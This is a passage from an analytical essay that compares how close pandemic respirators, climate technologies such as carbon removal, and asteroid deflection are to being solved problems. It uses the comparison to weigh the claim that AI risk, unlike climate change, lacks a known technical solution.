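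Esvelt estimates that someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to roughly 10,000 infectious units of virus. The table shows roughly how many would get through.

| Protection factor | Only the healthy person wears a mask | Both wear masks that also filter breath going out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 (powered respirator) | 1 | far less than 1 |

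Two people in elastomeric respirators would be fairly safe from each other even with a virus as contagious as measles if Snyder-Beattie is right, but not if Gopal and colleagues are right. The dispute matters much less for a less contagious virus. In the earlier example, cutting transmission by just over two thirds was enough to make the epidemic shrink, and masks with a factor of 10 would cut it by 90 per cent wherever people wore them.

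The critics have the better evidence about untrained users. Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear the masks properly because they would be afraid of dying, but people in Singapore failed to do so because they lacked the skill, which fear would not give them. Training does seem to help, and governments could provide it before a pandemic. The evidence against disposable masks also doesn't necessarily apply to reusable ones. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) reports that N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza, but it lists elastomeric respirators among the better options.

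A government that agreed with the critics could buy powered respirators. At $600 each, the bottom of Snyder-Beattie's price range, 40 million would cost $24 billion, about 6 per cent of what the United States has spent on missile defence. Gopal and colleagues think a good design should cost about $200, but nobody makes one at that price yet. The case for spending money on respirators is therefore strong, but it is less clear that the equipment now on sale would be enough for the worst pathogens.

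Vaccines have worked in a real emergency, but they reached rich countries a year after COVID-19 began. Against a virus whose cases double every three days, they are still on the second of the four levels of solution, because nobody has made and delivered one nearly fast enough. Respirators are closest to the third level, and for moderately contagious viruses the remaining steps are mostly to buy them, store them and teach people to use them. Filtration has reached the third level in aircraft and hospitals but not in ordinary homes. Far-UVC and wastewater sequencing are on the second level, and defences against mirror bacteria loose in the environment have not got past the first. None of the general defences has faced a deliberate pandemic, so even a country with enough respirators in storage can't know in advance whether its power-station staff would wear them and go to work.

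## Carbon removal and the industries that are hard to clean up

Even climate change, the example Hinton chose for his contrast with AI, is not a clear-cut case. Scientists were arguing about whether the world had the technology to "stop burning carbon" long before he said it, and two of the best-known papers on the question appeared in the same journal less than two years apart.

In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, claimed that existing and pilot-stage technologies could keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level for a century or more. The physicist Martin Hoffert and his colleagues replied in *Science* in 2002 that this showed "misperceptions of technological readiness". They wanted "revolutionary changes" in energy technology, such as fusion, solar power stations in space and artificial photosynthesis. Hoffert was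 worried about the amount of power needed. In the abstract for a NASA talk, *Energy for a Greenhouse Planet*, he estimated that by mid-century people might need several times as much carbon-free power as the 10 terawatts they were getting from fossil fuels. Ten terawatts is the output of about 10,000 large nuclear reactors.

Princeton professors Pacala and Socolow disagreed with this view in 2004, writing in *Stabilization Wedges* that people could solve the climate problem for the next 50 years "simply by scaling up what we already know how to do".

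### Seven wedges

When Pacala and Socolow wrote, emissions were about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and on past trends would double by 2054. They proposed holding emissions level instead. On a graph, the gap between the rising line and the flat one is a triangle, which they divided into seven equal wedges. Each wedge represents a saving that grows from zero to a billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2054, for a total of 25 billion tonnes over the whole period.

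They described 15 ways to produce a wedge, all already in use on an industrial scale. Governments could build about twice as much nuclear capacity as then existed, 50 times as much wind power or 700 times as much solar. Another option was to bury carbon dioxide from power stations in 3,500 projects the size of Sleipner, a Norwegian scheme that pumps the gas under the North Sea. Halving the distance people drive fails Hardin's test because it requires them to change their behaviour, but nobody had to choose that option, since seven of the 15 wedges would be enough.

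The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Pacala and Socolow accepted that emissions would have to fall steeply after 2054, and that this would take revolutionary technology that had to be researched immediately. They also did not analyze costs. A technology can work in a few hundred places and still be too expensive to expand 700-fold, so in 2004 some of their wedges had not yet reached the third of the four levels of solution, which includes a bearable price.

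Grist's *Climate Stability Possible with Current Technology, Researchers Say* contrasted the paper with the view of President Bush's energy secretary, who had stressed the need for "revolutionary technologies". Pacala said the study "proves we have the technology several times over". That December, in another piece titled *Stabilization Wedges*, an abstract for a United Nations workshop in Buenos Aires, Socolow (2004) wrote that the world could not excuse inaction by saying the technology wasn't ready.

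### What cheap solar power settled

For electricity and cars, the past 20 years have mostly proved Pacala and Socolow right. When they wrote, the world had about 3 gigawatts of solar panels, and a wedge needed 2,000. The world passed that total around the end of 2024, roughly 30 years early. Wind power is more than halfway to a wedge. Since 2010 the cost of electricity from new solar farms has fallen by about 90 per cent and from onshore wind farms by about 70 per cent. Battery packs have become cheaper about as fast as solar.

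None of this took new physics. Scientists discovered in the late 1830s that light can produce a current, and a prototype solar cell followed in the 1880s, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*. Solar power still didn't supply 1 per cent of the world's electricity until 2015. The IEA attributes the recent boom in renewables and electric cars partly to mass manufacturing and falling costs. Electric cars made up nearly 15 per cent of car sales in 2022, and the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* expects 27 per cent this year.

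Pacala and Socolow didn't foresee all of it. Their list includes cars that run on hydrogen but none that run on batteries. Even so, they were much closer to being right than Hoffert was, since no grid gets power from fusion, space-based solar stations or artificial photosynthesis.

But emissions did not stay level. IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot* puts carbon dioxide from energy at 38 billion tonnes in 2024, which is about 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon. Pacala and Socolow's rising line, which assumed no effort to cut emissions, stood at 9.8 billion for that year. People built the solar wedge decades early, but emissions still exceeded the line because much of the new solar power met new demand instead of replacing coal. Governments could have closed more coal plants, so this part of the record fits Hinton's complaint about political will well.

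Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, a summary of the agency's latest annual outlook, that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Pacala and Socolow's plan allowed 50 years of level emissions before a steep fall. Because of the delay in cutting emissions, scenarios that meet the Paris goal now need that fall at once, so the technologies that Pacala and Socolow expected people to need after 2054 have become urgent about 30 years sooner.

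### How much of the answer is not yet on sale

The IEA's Net Zero Emissions scenario describes a path on which, by 2050, the world's energy system adds no more carbon dioxide to the air than it removes. In the 2021 version, 46 per cent of the emissions cuts in 2050 came from technologies that were not yet on the market. In the 2023 update, the share fell to around 35 per cent, partly because companies had started selling products such as sodium-ion batteries.

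The share has probably moved again since then, but it is hard to say how far. IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) records 50 cases in 2025 of emerging energy technologies moving up the agency's readiness scale, but also delayed and cancelled hydrogen projects, and pioneering plants that needed emergency funding or cut jobs. Hauber (2026), in *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage (CCUS)*, finds that over 82 per cent of the cuts in the 2025 scenario come from renewables, electrification, fuel switching and greater efficiency. This figure can't be used to update the 35 per cent, because it counts even an electric furnace that nobody has yet built at full size as electrification.

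The IEA thinks the world can reach net zero without "fundamentally new scientific concepts", and describes even the most ambitious improvements in its scenario as incremental compared with the discovery of solar cells or batteries. The remaining work is therefore mostly development, which can still fail. The agency lists solid-state batteries, hydrogen cars and carbon capture at fossil-fuel power stations among the technologies that have disappointed people who expected them sooner.

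### Cement, steel and aircraft

Much of the unfinished work is in the hard-to-abate sectors, industries such as cement, steel and aviation whose emissions have no cheap, mature substitute.

Cement makers have a problem of chemistry. They heat limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate, until it splits into lime and carbon dioxide:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Cement makers heat limestone to produce lime. Every 100 tonnes of pure calcium carbonate yields 56 tonnes of lime and releases 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A kiln that ran entirely on clean electricity would release just as much carbon dioxide from the stone, which accounts for about 60 per cent of a typical cement works' emissions. Hinton's advice to stop burning carbon would therefore deal with less than half of the problem.

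Cement manufacturers can replace some of the lime with clay or slag, or capture the carbon dioxide and bury it. Heidelberg Materials opened the first full-size capture plant at a cement works in June 2025, at Brevik in Norway, with the Norwegian government paying most of the cost. The company designed it to capture about 400,000 tonnes a year, half of what the works emits. Limestone in the world's kilns gives off roughly 1.5 billion tonnes a year, so capturing all of it would take nearly 4,000 plants of that size. Concrete slowly reabsorbs carbon dioxide as it ages, and *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount at 700 million tonnes a year.

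In steelmaking, carbon has two jobs. It heats the furnace, and it also pulls the oxygen out of iron ore, leaving metal and carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can do the second job and leaves water instead:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

Steelmakers first produced fossil-free steel this way in 2021. But blast furnaces still make about 70 per cent of the world's steel, according to the IEA's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025*, and early commercial plants that run only on hydrogen would cost an estimated 50 to 140 per cent more. Stegra, which is building a large hydrogen steelworks in northern Sweden, had to seek about €1 billion more in 2025.

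Most people who buy things made of steel would hardly notice the extra cost. If ordinary steel costs $600 a tonne to make, clean steel would add between $300 and $840 to the cost of a car that contains a tonne of it. But a steelmaker that paid the difference alone would lose its customers to competitors that didn't. The obstacle is almost entirely a lack of political will, since engineers already know what to build and a rule that applied to every steelmaker would solve the problem.

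Aviation is harder to clean up. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery, and although electric motors waste less energy than jet engines, a battery-powered airliner could not cross an ocean. In 2023 the IEA thought that electric planes for up to 20 passengers might enter service by 2026, but Eviation, which had flown a nine-seat prototype, laid off most of its staff in early 2025. Airlines can burn cleaner fuel in their existing engines, but it makes up less than 1 per cent of what they use, and most of it comes from waste fats and oils, which are in short supply. Chemists can also make jet fuel from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide. This fuel works in existing aircraft but costs several times as much as ordinary jet fuel.

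### Why net zero needs removal

Some of these emissions will probably continue for decades, and the temperature will keep rising as long as people add more carbon dioxide to the air than they remove. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it durably. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) say in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* that the world will need it to stop the warming unless emissions end completely. In the scenarios they examined that meet the Paris goal at the lowest cost, at least 80 per cent of the reduction needed to reach net zero comes from cutting emissions, and the rest comes from removal.

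A second reason is that the world has acted late. The IEA now considers warming above 1.5°C inevitable. Evans reports that the agency's newest scenario returns to 1.5°C by 2100 only after reaching 1.7°C and staying above 1.5°C for decades. Ending emissions would not lower the temperature that far, so the return would also require removing carbon dioxide emitted years earlier. The IEA calls the technologies for doing this "expensive and unproven at scale".

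*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2026) sets three conditions for removal: the carbon dioxide must come from the atmosphere, the storage must be durable, and people must have made it happen. Capturing the gas from a coal plant's chimney fails the first condition, because it only keeps fossil carbon from reaching the air. Jet fuel made from captured carbon dioxide fails the second, because burning it soon returns the carbon to the air. A forest that grows without human help fails the third.

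The table uses estimates from Smith and colleagues. The forest figure is an average for 2014 to 2023, and the others are for 2025.

| Method | How it works | Tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|---|
| New and restored forests | Trees take in carbon dioxide as they grow | 2.2 billion |
| Biochar | Producers heat plant material with little oxygen, making a charcoal that decays slowly | 1.46 million |
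| Bioenergy with capture | Plants take in carbon dioxide, and operators turn them into energy and bury the gas this releases | 510,000 |
| Biomass storage | Companies bury wood or plant waste so that it can't rot | 50,000 |
| Enhanced weathering | Farmers spread crushed rock, which reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater | 3,800 |
| Direct air capture | Fans push air over chemicals that bind carbon dioxide | at most about 30,000 |

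The last figure is an upper limit, calculated by subtracting what the other methods removed from the 2.04 million tonnes that all the newer methods removed together. Forests account for 99.9 per cent of all removal.

Planting trees is cheap and anyone can do it, but fire or logging can undo the work. Smith and colleagues think the true figure for forests is probably lower than 2.2 billion tonnes, because the models behind it leave out natural disturbances. Forests also compete with farms for land, as would large-scale bioenergy. In 2004 Pacala and Socolow calculated that one wedge of biofuel would take up about a sixth of the world's cropland.

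Three bioenergy plants with carbon capture operated in 2025, all in the United States, and together they removed less carbon dioxide than the industry did in 2023. The largest, in Illinois, stopped injecting carbon dioxide for nearly a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir. Enhanced weathering needs no reservoir, but the carbon ends up dissolved in soil water, rivers and eventually the sea, so it is difficult to measure how much a given field has removed.

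### The energy floor for direct air capture

Direct air capture needs little land, and its operators can measure how much carbon dioxide they collect. Its main drawback is that it uses a lot of energy, because carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 per cent of the air. A machine that catches half of the carbon dioxide passing through it has to process about 2.6 million cubic metres of air to collect one tonne, enough air to fill a thousand Olympic swimming pools.

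Thermodynamics gives a minimum for the work of separating a gas from a mixture. For a small amount of gas, the minimum per mole is

*W* = *RT* ln(1/*x*)

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *x* is the share of the mixture that the gas makes up. At room temperature *RT* is 2.48 kilojoules per mole. With *x* at 0.000425, the logarithm is 7.76 and the minimum is 19.2 kilojoules. It rises to about 20 if the machine catches half of the carbon dioxide, because the remaining gas becomes more dilute. A tonne contains about 22,700 moles, so the floor is a little over 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about $6.

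The minimum work needed to separate carbon dioxide from a gas rises only logarithmically as the carbon dioxide gets more dilute, which helps engineers who want to capture it from the air. Carbon dioxide is nearly 300 times more concentrated in a coal plant's exhaust than in air, but the minimum work to separate it from air is only about four times as much.

Present designs for direct air capture use roughly 1,500 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide, or 12 to 20 times the theoretical minimum. Most of this energy is heat, used mainly to make the chemicals release the carbon dioxide they have caught. Heat costs less than electricity and can do less work, so the comparison slightly overstates how inefficient these designs are. No real plant will reach the minimum, and even mature separation processes in the chemical industry use several times their own.

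At 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would take energy equal to about a fifteenth of the world's electricity. The energy would have to be clean, because a coal plant supplying it would emit nearly two tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne captured. The machinery is an added expense. Edwards and colleagues find that removal costs from less than $10 to more than $1,000 a tonne, depending on the method, and early direct air capture plants are near the expensive end. The calculation shows that no law of nature prevents a much lower price, but not that anyone will achieve one.

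### Tonnes removed and tonnes needed

Edwards and colleagues report that the most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C involve removing about 8.75 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050, four times as much as today. Governments have pledged 3.6 billion. Forests can supply only part of the difference, so the newer methods have to grow enormously. They have recently grown by about 40 per cent a year, and the table shows what would happen if that rate continued.

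| Year | Needed from newer methods (million tonnes) | If 40% growth continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 2 |
| 2030 | 70 | 11 |
| 2035 | 360 | 59 |
| 2050 | 3,500 | 9,200 |

Growth of 40 per cent a year would miss the targets for 2030 and 2035 by a factor of six and then overshoot the one for 2050. The 2050 figure offers little reassurance, because hardly any industry keeps up such a rate for 25 years. Solar power is an exception, having grown by nearly 40 per cent a year for two decades after 2004. But solar panels produce electricity, which people want to buy. Nobody benefits privately from a tonne of carbon dioxide underground, so demand for carbon removal has to come from laws or from companies that choose to pay for it.

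Microsoft has bought 82 per cent of the credits for newer kinds of carbon removal, and it recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals in government support and company targets. Plants operating or under construction could remove 8.4 million tonnes a year by 2030, but in recent years companies have delivered only about a fifth of the growth they planned.

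How much each method could ever remove is also uncertain. The estimates collected in *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) range from less than a billion tonnes a year to several tens of billions. Edwards and colleagues trust the low end more, which is around a billion for most methods. At that level, the world would need several methods at once. Resources for the Future, in its *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), accepts that bringing the temperature back down is technically possible but warns of difficult choices about land and water.

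### Would better policy finish the job?

Someone who accepts the contrast can reply that all this concerns the last part of the problem. About two thirds of the cuts in the IEA's 2023 scenario use technology already on the market, and governments have been slow to use even that. Edwards and colleagues calculate that delaying emission cuts by ten years would greatly increase the amount of carbon dioxide people have to remove. Closing coal plants now would therefore reduce the need for unproven machines later.

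The same person can argue that policy decides whether the immature technologies mature. The IEA's history of clean energy supports this. American demand for power in space advanced solar cells, and the oil crisis of the 1970s advanced wind turbines in Denmark. At the time, rich countries spent about 0.1 per cent of their national income on public energy research. The IEA's member governments now spend about half that share, and energy start-ups have also been losing investors to AI companies. If governments made every cement buyer, steel buyer and airline pay for clean production, companies would have a reason to build many more plants like Brevik.

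This argument is strong, and close to decisive for steel, but it is weaker for carbon capture and removal. Solar panels became cheap because factories made millions of identical ones and improved a little each time. Hauber points out that carbon capture projects, by contrast, have custom designs and high running costs, and that the IEA has repeatedly cut its expectations for them. Direct air capture might get cheaper the way solar panels did if companies can build it from small, standard units. Governments can fund attempts to do this, but they can't guarantee that the price will fall.

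The price may not have to fall all the way. At $200 a tonne, removing 3.5 billion tonnes a year would cost $700 billion, around 0.6 per cent of what the world economy produces today. Governments would have to pay because there are no private buyers, but rich countries together spend more than that on defence. At $1,000 a tonne, the cost would be $3.5 trillion a year, and it is hard to imagine governments paying that.

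Hinton is mostly right about his own example. Hansson's claim that the solutions are all known doesn't hold for cement and flying, unless people use much less cement and fly much less. Engineers know how to remove carbon dioxide from a kiln's exhaust or from the open air, and they can say what a better machine would have to do. They don't yet know how to remove billions of tonnes cheaply, so even a willing government would have to wait while they worked on it.

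Solar power, wind power and electric cars have reached the third of the four levels of solution, because they work at full scale at a price people pay. Hydrogen steel and carbon capture at cement works are between the second and third levels, with a few large plants but no affordable way yet to build thousands. Long-distance aviation without fossil fuel, direct air capture, bioenergy with carbon capture and enhanced weathering are at the second level. Forests already remove carbon at the third level, but not nearly enough of it. The fourth level matters less here than it does for missiles, because carbon dioxide doesn't adapt to evade capture. Forests come closest to facing such a test, because they would have to keep their carbon stored through decades of the heat and drought they are meant to help prevent.

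## Asteroid deflection as a danger met mainly by engineering

Asteroids come about as close as any catastrophic danger to having a technical solution in Hardin's sense. Engineers need to find an asteroid early enough and push it hard enough. If a spacecraft can push it off course, nobody has to fly less, pay more for cement or trust a rival's promises. An asteroid isn't a by-product of anything people want, as carbon dioxide is, and neither one adapts to defeat the people trying to stop it.

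### Why a small push can be enough

The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so it travels its own width in seven minutes. An asteroid that arrives a few minutes early or late will miss it.

A push from behind makes an asteroid late, which sounds wrong at first. The extra speed lifts it into a slightly larger orbit, and a larger orbit takes longer to complete. *DART Mission Determination of Momentum Transfer* (2020) gives the relation for a circular orbit:

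Δ*P*/*P* = −3Δ*E*/2*E*

Here *P* is the time an orbit takes and *E* is the orbital energy, which is −½*v*² per kilogram for an asteroid moving at speed *v*. A small push Δ*v* adds *v*Δ*v* to the energy, so the orbit becomes longer by a fraction 3Δ*v*/*v*. The asteroid falls a little further behind on every lap, and after a time *t* it is behind by

*d* ≈ 3 × Δ*v* × *t*

Ten years is about 316 million seconds. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before impact therefore moves it by 3 × 0.01 × 316 million metres, or about 9,500 kilometres, which is roughly one and a half times the Earth's radius.

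The margin is smaller than it looks because the Earth's gravity pulls passing objects inwards. An asteroid approaching at 15 kilometres per second must be heading for a point at least about 8,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre to miss the surface. The formula also assumes a circular orbit, and only part of the shift may carry the asteroid away from the Earth. Still, it shows why warning time matters so much. With 20 years, a change of half a centimetre per second would produce the same shift, while with one year it would take ten centimetres per second.

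### The DART test

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre-wide asteroid, to see how far the impact would move it. Dimorphos orbits a 730-metre asteroid called Didymos, and neither threatened the Earth. The spacecraft hit at 6.1 kilometres per second, and Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) gives its mass as 580 kilograms. The mission, called the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), cost about $325 million, not much more than one American missile defence test.

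The moonlet Dimorphos made a good target because astronomers could time its orbit around the asteroid Didymos. It moved at only about 17.5 centimetres per second, so a change of a few millimetres per second would measurably alter the time it took to complete an orbit. The same change would be hard to detect in an asteroid's path around the Sun.

Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11.92 hours to complete each orbit. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, report that the orbit would have shortened by about seven minutes if the spacecraft had transferred only its own momentum. It shortened by 33 minutes, and two independent analyses of telescope and radar observations gave the same result. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) cites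 a refined figure of 33.24 minutes, 27 times NASA's minimum.

Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the impact had slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. The formula for asteroids orbiting the Sun also applies to Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos. Three times the change in speed is 4.6 per cent of Dimorphos's original orbital speed of 17.5 centimetres per second, so its 11.92-hour orbit should have shortened by 4.6 per cent, or 33 minutes.

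### How debris multiplied the push

The extra push came from rock and dust that the impact threw back the way the spacecraft had come. The recoil pushed Dimorphos the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Physicists measure this effect with a factor called β, which is roughly the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings. A β of 1 means the debris adds nothing, while a β of 2 means it doubles the push.

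Before the test, nobody could calculate β precisely. *Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022), a summary of the mission's simulations and experiments, predicted values from 1 to 5. Even after the test, Cheng and colleagues could only narrow the range to between 2.2 and 4.9, because they didn't know the mass of Dimorphos, and a heavier asteroid needs more momentum for the same change in speed.

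Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, estimated β without assuming a mass for Dimorphos. They built a computer model of the debris and adjusted it until it matched images from the Hubble telescope and a small Italian probe that had flown past minutes after the impact. From the total momentum of the debris, they calculated a β of 2.13 ± 0.19. In one representative simulation, the 4 per cent of the debris by mass that left faster than one metre per second supplied 71 per cent of the extra push.

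Song and colleagues estimated from the measured deflection that Dimorphos has a density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre, less than half that of solid rock. If they are right, Dimorphos is a loose heap of rubble with a lot of empty space inside.

### Hera's first weeks

The European spacecraft Hera, which can check this, reached the two asteroids in November 2026. ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids* reports that Hera has begun its first phase of measurements from 25 to 30 kilometres away.

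Hera's first images show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos, so that one side looks flattened. The far side appears undamaged. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards the Earth, but it is now tumbling, according to Astronomy Now. Hera has also detected hundreds of boulders moving around the pair, ranging in size from a football to a washing machine, which surprised the mission's scientists.

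Hera has not yet measured Dimorphos's mass. That measurement should settle the value of β for this impact, but it won't settle it for other asteroids. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) suggests that the high value may reflect the physical properties of this particular target. A very porous asteroid might absorb the impact and throw out little debris. A loosely bound one might break apart if hit much harder, and some of the pieces could still be heading for Earth.

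The remedy is to hit more asteroids. The Washington Times (2026) reports that China plans its own impact test, with a launch in 2027.

### From a test to a defence

DART's push would have been too weak to save the Earth from an asteroid like Dimorphos with ten years' notice. It changed the asteroid's speed by 2.7 millimetres per second, which would have shifted its position by about 2,600 kilometres in that time, or 0.4 of the Earth's radius. A change of one centimetre per second would have needed a spacecraft 3.7 times as heavy.

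The table scales up from DART's result. It assumes the same impact speed, density and extra push from debris, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Width of asteroid | Spacecraft mass needed for a push of 1 cm/s |
|---|---|
| 140 metres | 1.7 tonnes |
| 300 metres | 17 tonnes |
| 500 metres | 78 tonnes |
| 1 kilometre | 620 tonnes |

Existing rockets could easily carry the mass in the first row, and could carry that in the second with one or several launches. The mass in the last row is greater than that of the International Space Station. With ten years' warning, ramming would therefore work well against asteroids a few hundred metres across but poorly against those large enough to cause a global catastrophe, which are fortunately also the easiest to see.

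### Finding them first

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so the search is about 95 per cent complete. None of the known ones is on course to hit the Earth this century.

The search for smaller asteroids is much less advanced. An asteroid 140 metres across could devastate a region, and in 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those that size or larger by 2020. NASA missed the deadline. By August 2025 astronomers had found 11,373 and estimated that about 14,000 remained, which makes the search about 45 per cent complete. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put it at about 40 per cent. An older NASA page gives a discovery rate of about 500 a year, at which astronomers would need another 23 years to reach the target.

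Two new instruments should speed this up. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile is surveying the whole southern sky every few nights, and *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) estimates that its survey will find about 72 per cent of near-Earth objects over 140 metres. But the survey takes ten years, and an asteroid could arrive before it is found. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulated objects on course to hit the Earth. In the simulation, Rubin found 79.7 per cent of those over 140 metres, but only 39 per cent more than a year before impact. A year is hardly enough to build a spacecraft, let alone fly it to the asteroid and wait for the push to take effect.

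The other instrument is NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope. Some asteroids are as dark as charcoal, and others stay close to the Sun in the sky, where telescopes on the ground can't observe them. NEO Surveyor will detect their heat instead of reflected sunlight, from 1.5 million kilometres away from the Earth. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027 and run the survey for at least five years. NASA (2026) reported in October that engineers were still preparing its sunshade. Even if the mission stays on schedule, the survey Congress wanted by 2020 will not be finished before late 2032.

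Comets are harder to deflect than asteroids because many come from the outer solar system and nobody sees them until they are approaching the inner planets. Astronomers discovered Comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and it passed close to Mars 21 months later. If a spacecraft pushed a comet only six months before impact, the resulting delay would have no time to build up over repeated orbits, and moving the comet 9,500 kilometres would take a change in speed of about 60 centimetres per second. Comets are a small part of the overall risk, but no spacecraft built so far could deflect one that late.

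### The alarm over 2024 YR4

In late 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid about 60 metres wide, big enough to destroy a city. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon worked out that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that it triggered the first threat notice ever issued by the International Asteroid Warning Network, through which observatories share their findings. The Space Review reports that the estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1 per cent by 18 February 2025. A few days later it fell to almost zero.

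The rise and sudden fall alarmed people, but such estimates normally change this way. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 400,000 kilometres long. The Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of it, so the chance of impact is about 3 per cent. If better observations halve the length of the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. More observations then usually show that the Earth is off the line.

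Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. By spring 2025 it was too faint for ordinary telescopes, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again. Then a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to see it. The resulting observations cut the uncertainty about its path more than thirtyfold. *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* describes them as the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far. The asteroid will pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface, according to NASA. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the team also ruled out a collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

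The warning system worked. No deflection was needed, but no system existed to carry it out. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, said in February 2026 that "we would not have any way to go and deflect it" if something like 2024 YR4 had been on course for the Earth.

The decision would have been harder if the chance of hitting the Earth had been 3 per cent when the asteroid faded from view. Waiting until 2028 for certainty would have left about four years to build a spacecraft, reach the asteroid and let the push take effect. Starting at once would have meant a 97 per cent chance of wasting a few hundred million dollars. Spending that much to protect a city would probably have been worthwhile, but somebody would have had to approve it.

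### Where politics comes in

Chabot thinks preparation is the main thing missing, and says "We could be prepared for this threat." The usual obstacle is money. According to The Washington Times, a 2025 report by NASA's inspector general found that funding constraints had helped delay NEO Surveyor's projected launch from 2026 to 2028, and that its estimated cost had risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The White House then proposed cutting NASA's whole budget by a quarter, but Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. Few people oppose the work itself. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes broad bipartisan support at a congressional hearing, where members heard that the telescope was running several months ahead of its committed date.

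Nuclear explosives are more contentious, but they are the only known tool with enough energy to deflect a kilometre-wide asteroid, or a smaller one found late. A device exploding nearby would vaporise a thin layer of the surface, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid the other way. Nobody has tried this. The partial test ban of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, and other countries might suspect that a warhead kept ready for asteroids had another purpose.

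No treaty specifies who decides on a deflection. This could matter a great deal if a mission only partly worked. A push as weak as DART's, made ten years before the expected impact, could move the point of impact by about the distance from London to Istanbul, which might put a previously safe country in the way. Space agencies have an advisory group to plan for such a case, but it can't order or forbid a launch.

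These disputes are minor compared with those over warheads or coal, and the engineering has moved quickly by comparison. In 2021 nobody knew whether debris from an impact would add nothing to the push on an asteroid or multiply it by five. Engineers found out by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid of a realistic size, and a miss would have done little harm beyond wasting the spacecraft. They can repeat the test on other asteroids until they can predict the results reliably, whereas a failed full-scale test of a superintelligence might itself be the catastrophe.

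Deflecting an asteroid of 100 to 300 metres with at least ten years' warning is close to the third of the four levels of solution. DART changed the orbit of an asteroid in this size range at an affordable cost, but a real threat would need a stronger push, and nobody keeps a spacecraft ready. Detection has reached the third level for asteroids wider than a kilometre, but not for those of 140 metres. Nuclear deflection and stopping a comet at short notice are possible in principle. An asteroid cannot respond to countermeasures, so the fourth level requires only a test in a real emergency. The warning network came close to such a test with 2024 YR4, but nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid.

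## Whether not building advanced AI counts as a solution

People can't avoid an asteroid by giving something up. They could avoid a superintelligence by not building one, and some of those who worry most about AI want governments to order exactly that. If such an order counts as a solution, the contrast is in trouble however hard alignment turns out to be. The argument goes like this:

1. People who draw the contrast say that climate change has a known solution, which is to stop burning carbon.
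2. That solution is abstention, because it removes the danger by ending the activity that causes it.
3. AI has an abstention too, which is not to build superintelligence.
4. If abstention counts as a solution to one danger, it counts as a solution to the other.
5. So either AI also has a known solution that awaits political will, or climate change doesn't have one.

The second step is the weakest. For cars and electricity, Hinton's advice now passes Hardin's test, so this part of climate change is solvable without counting abstention as a solution.

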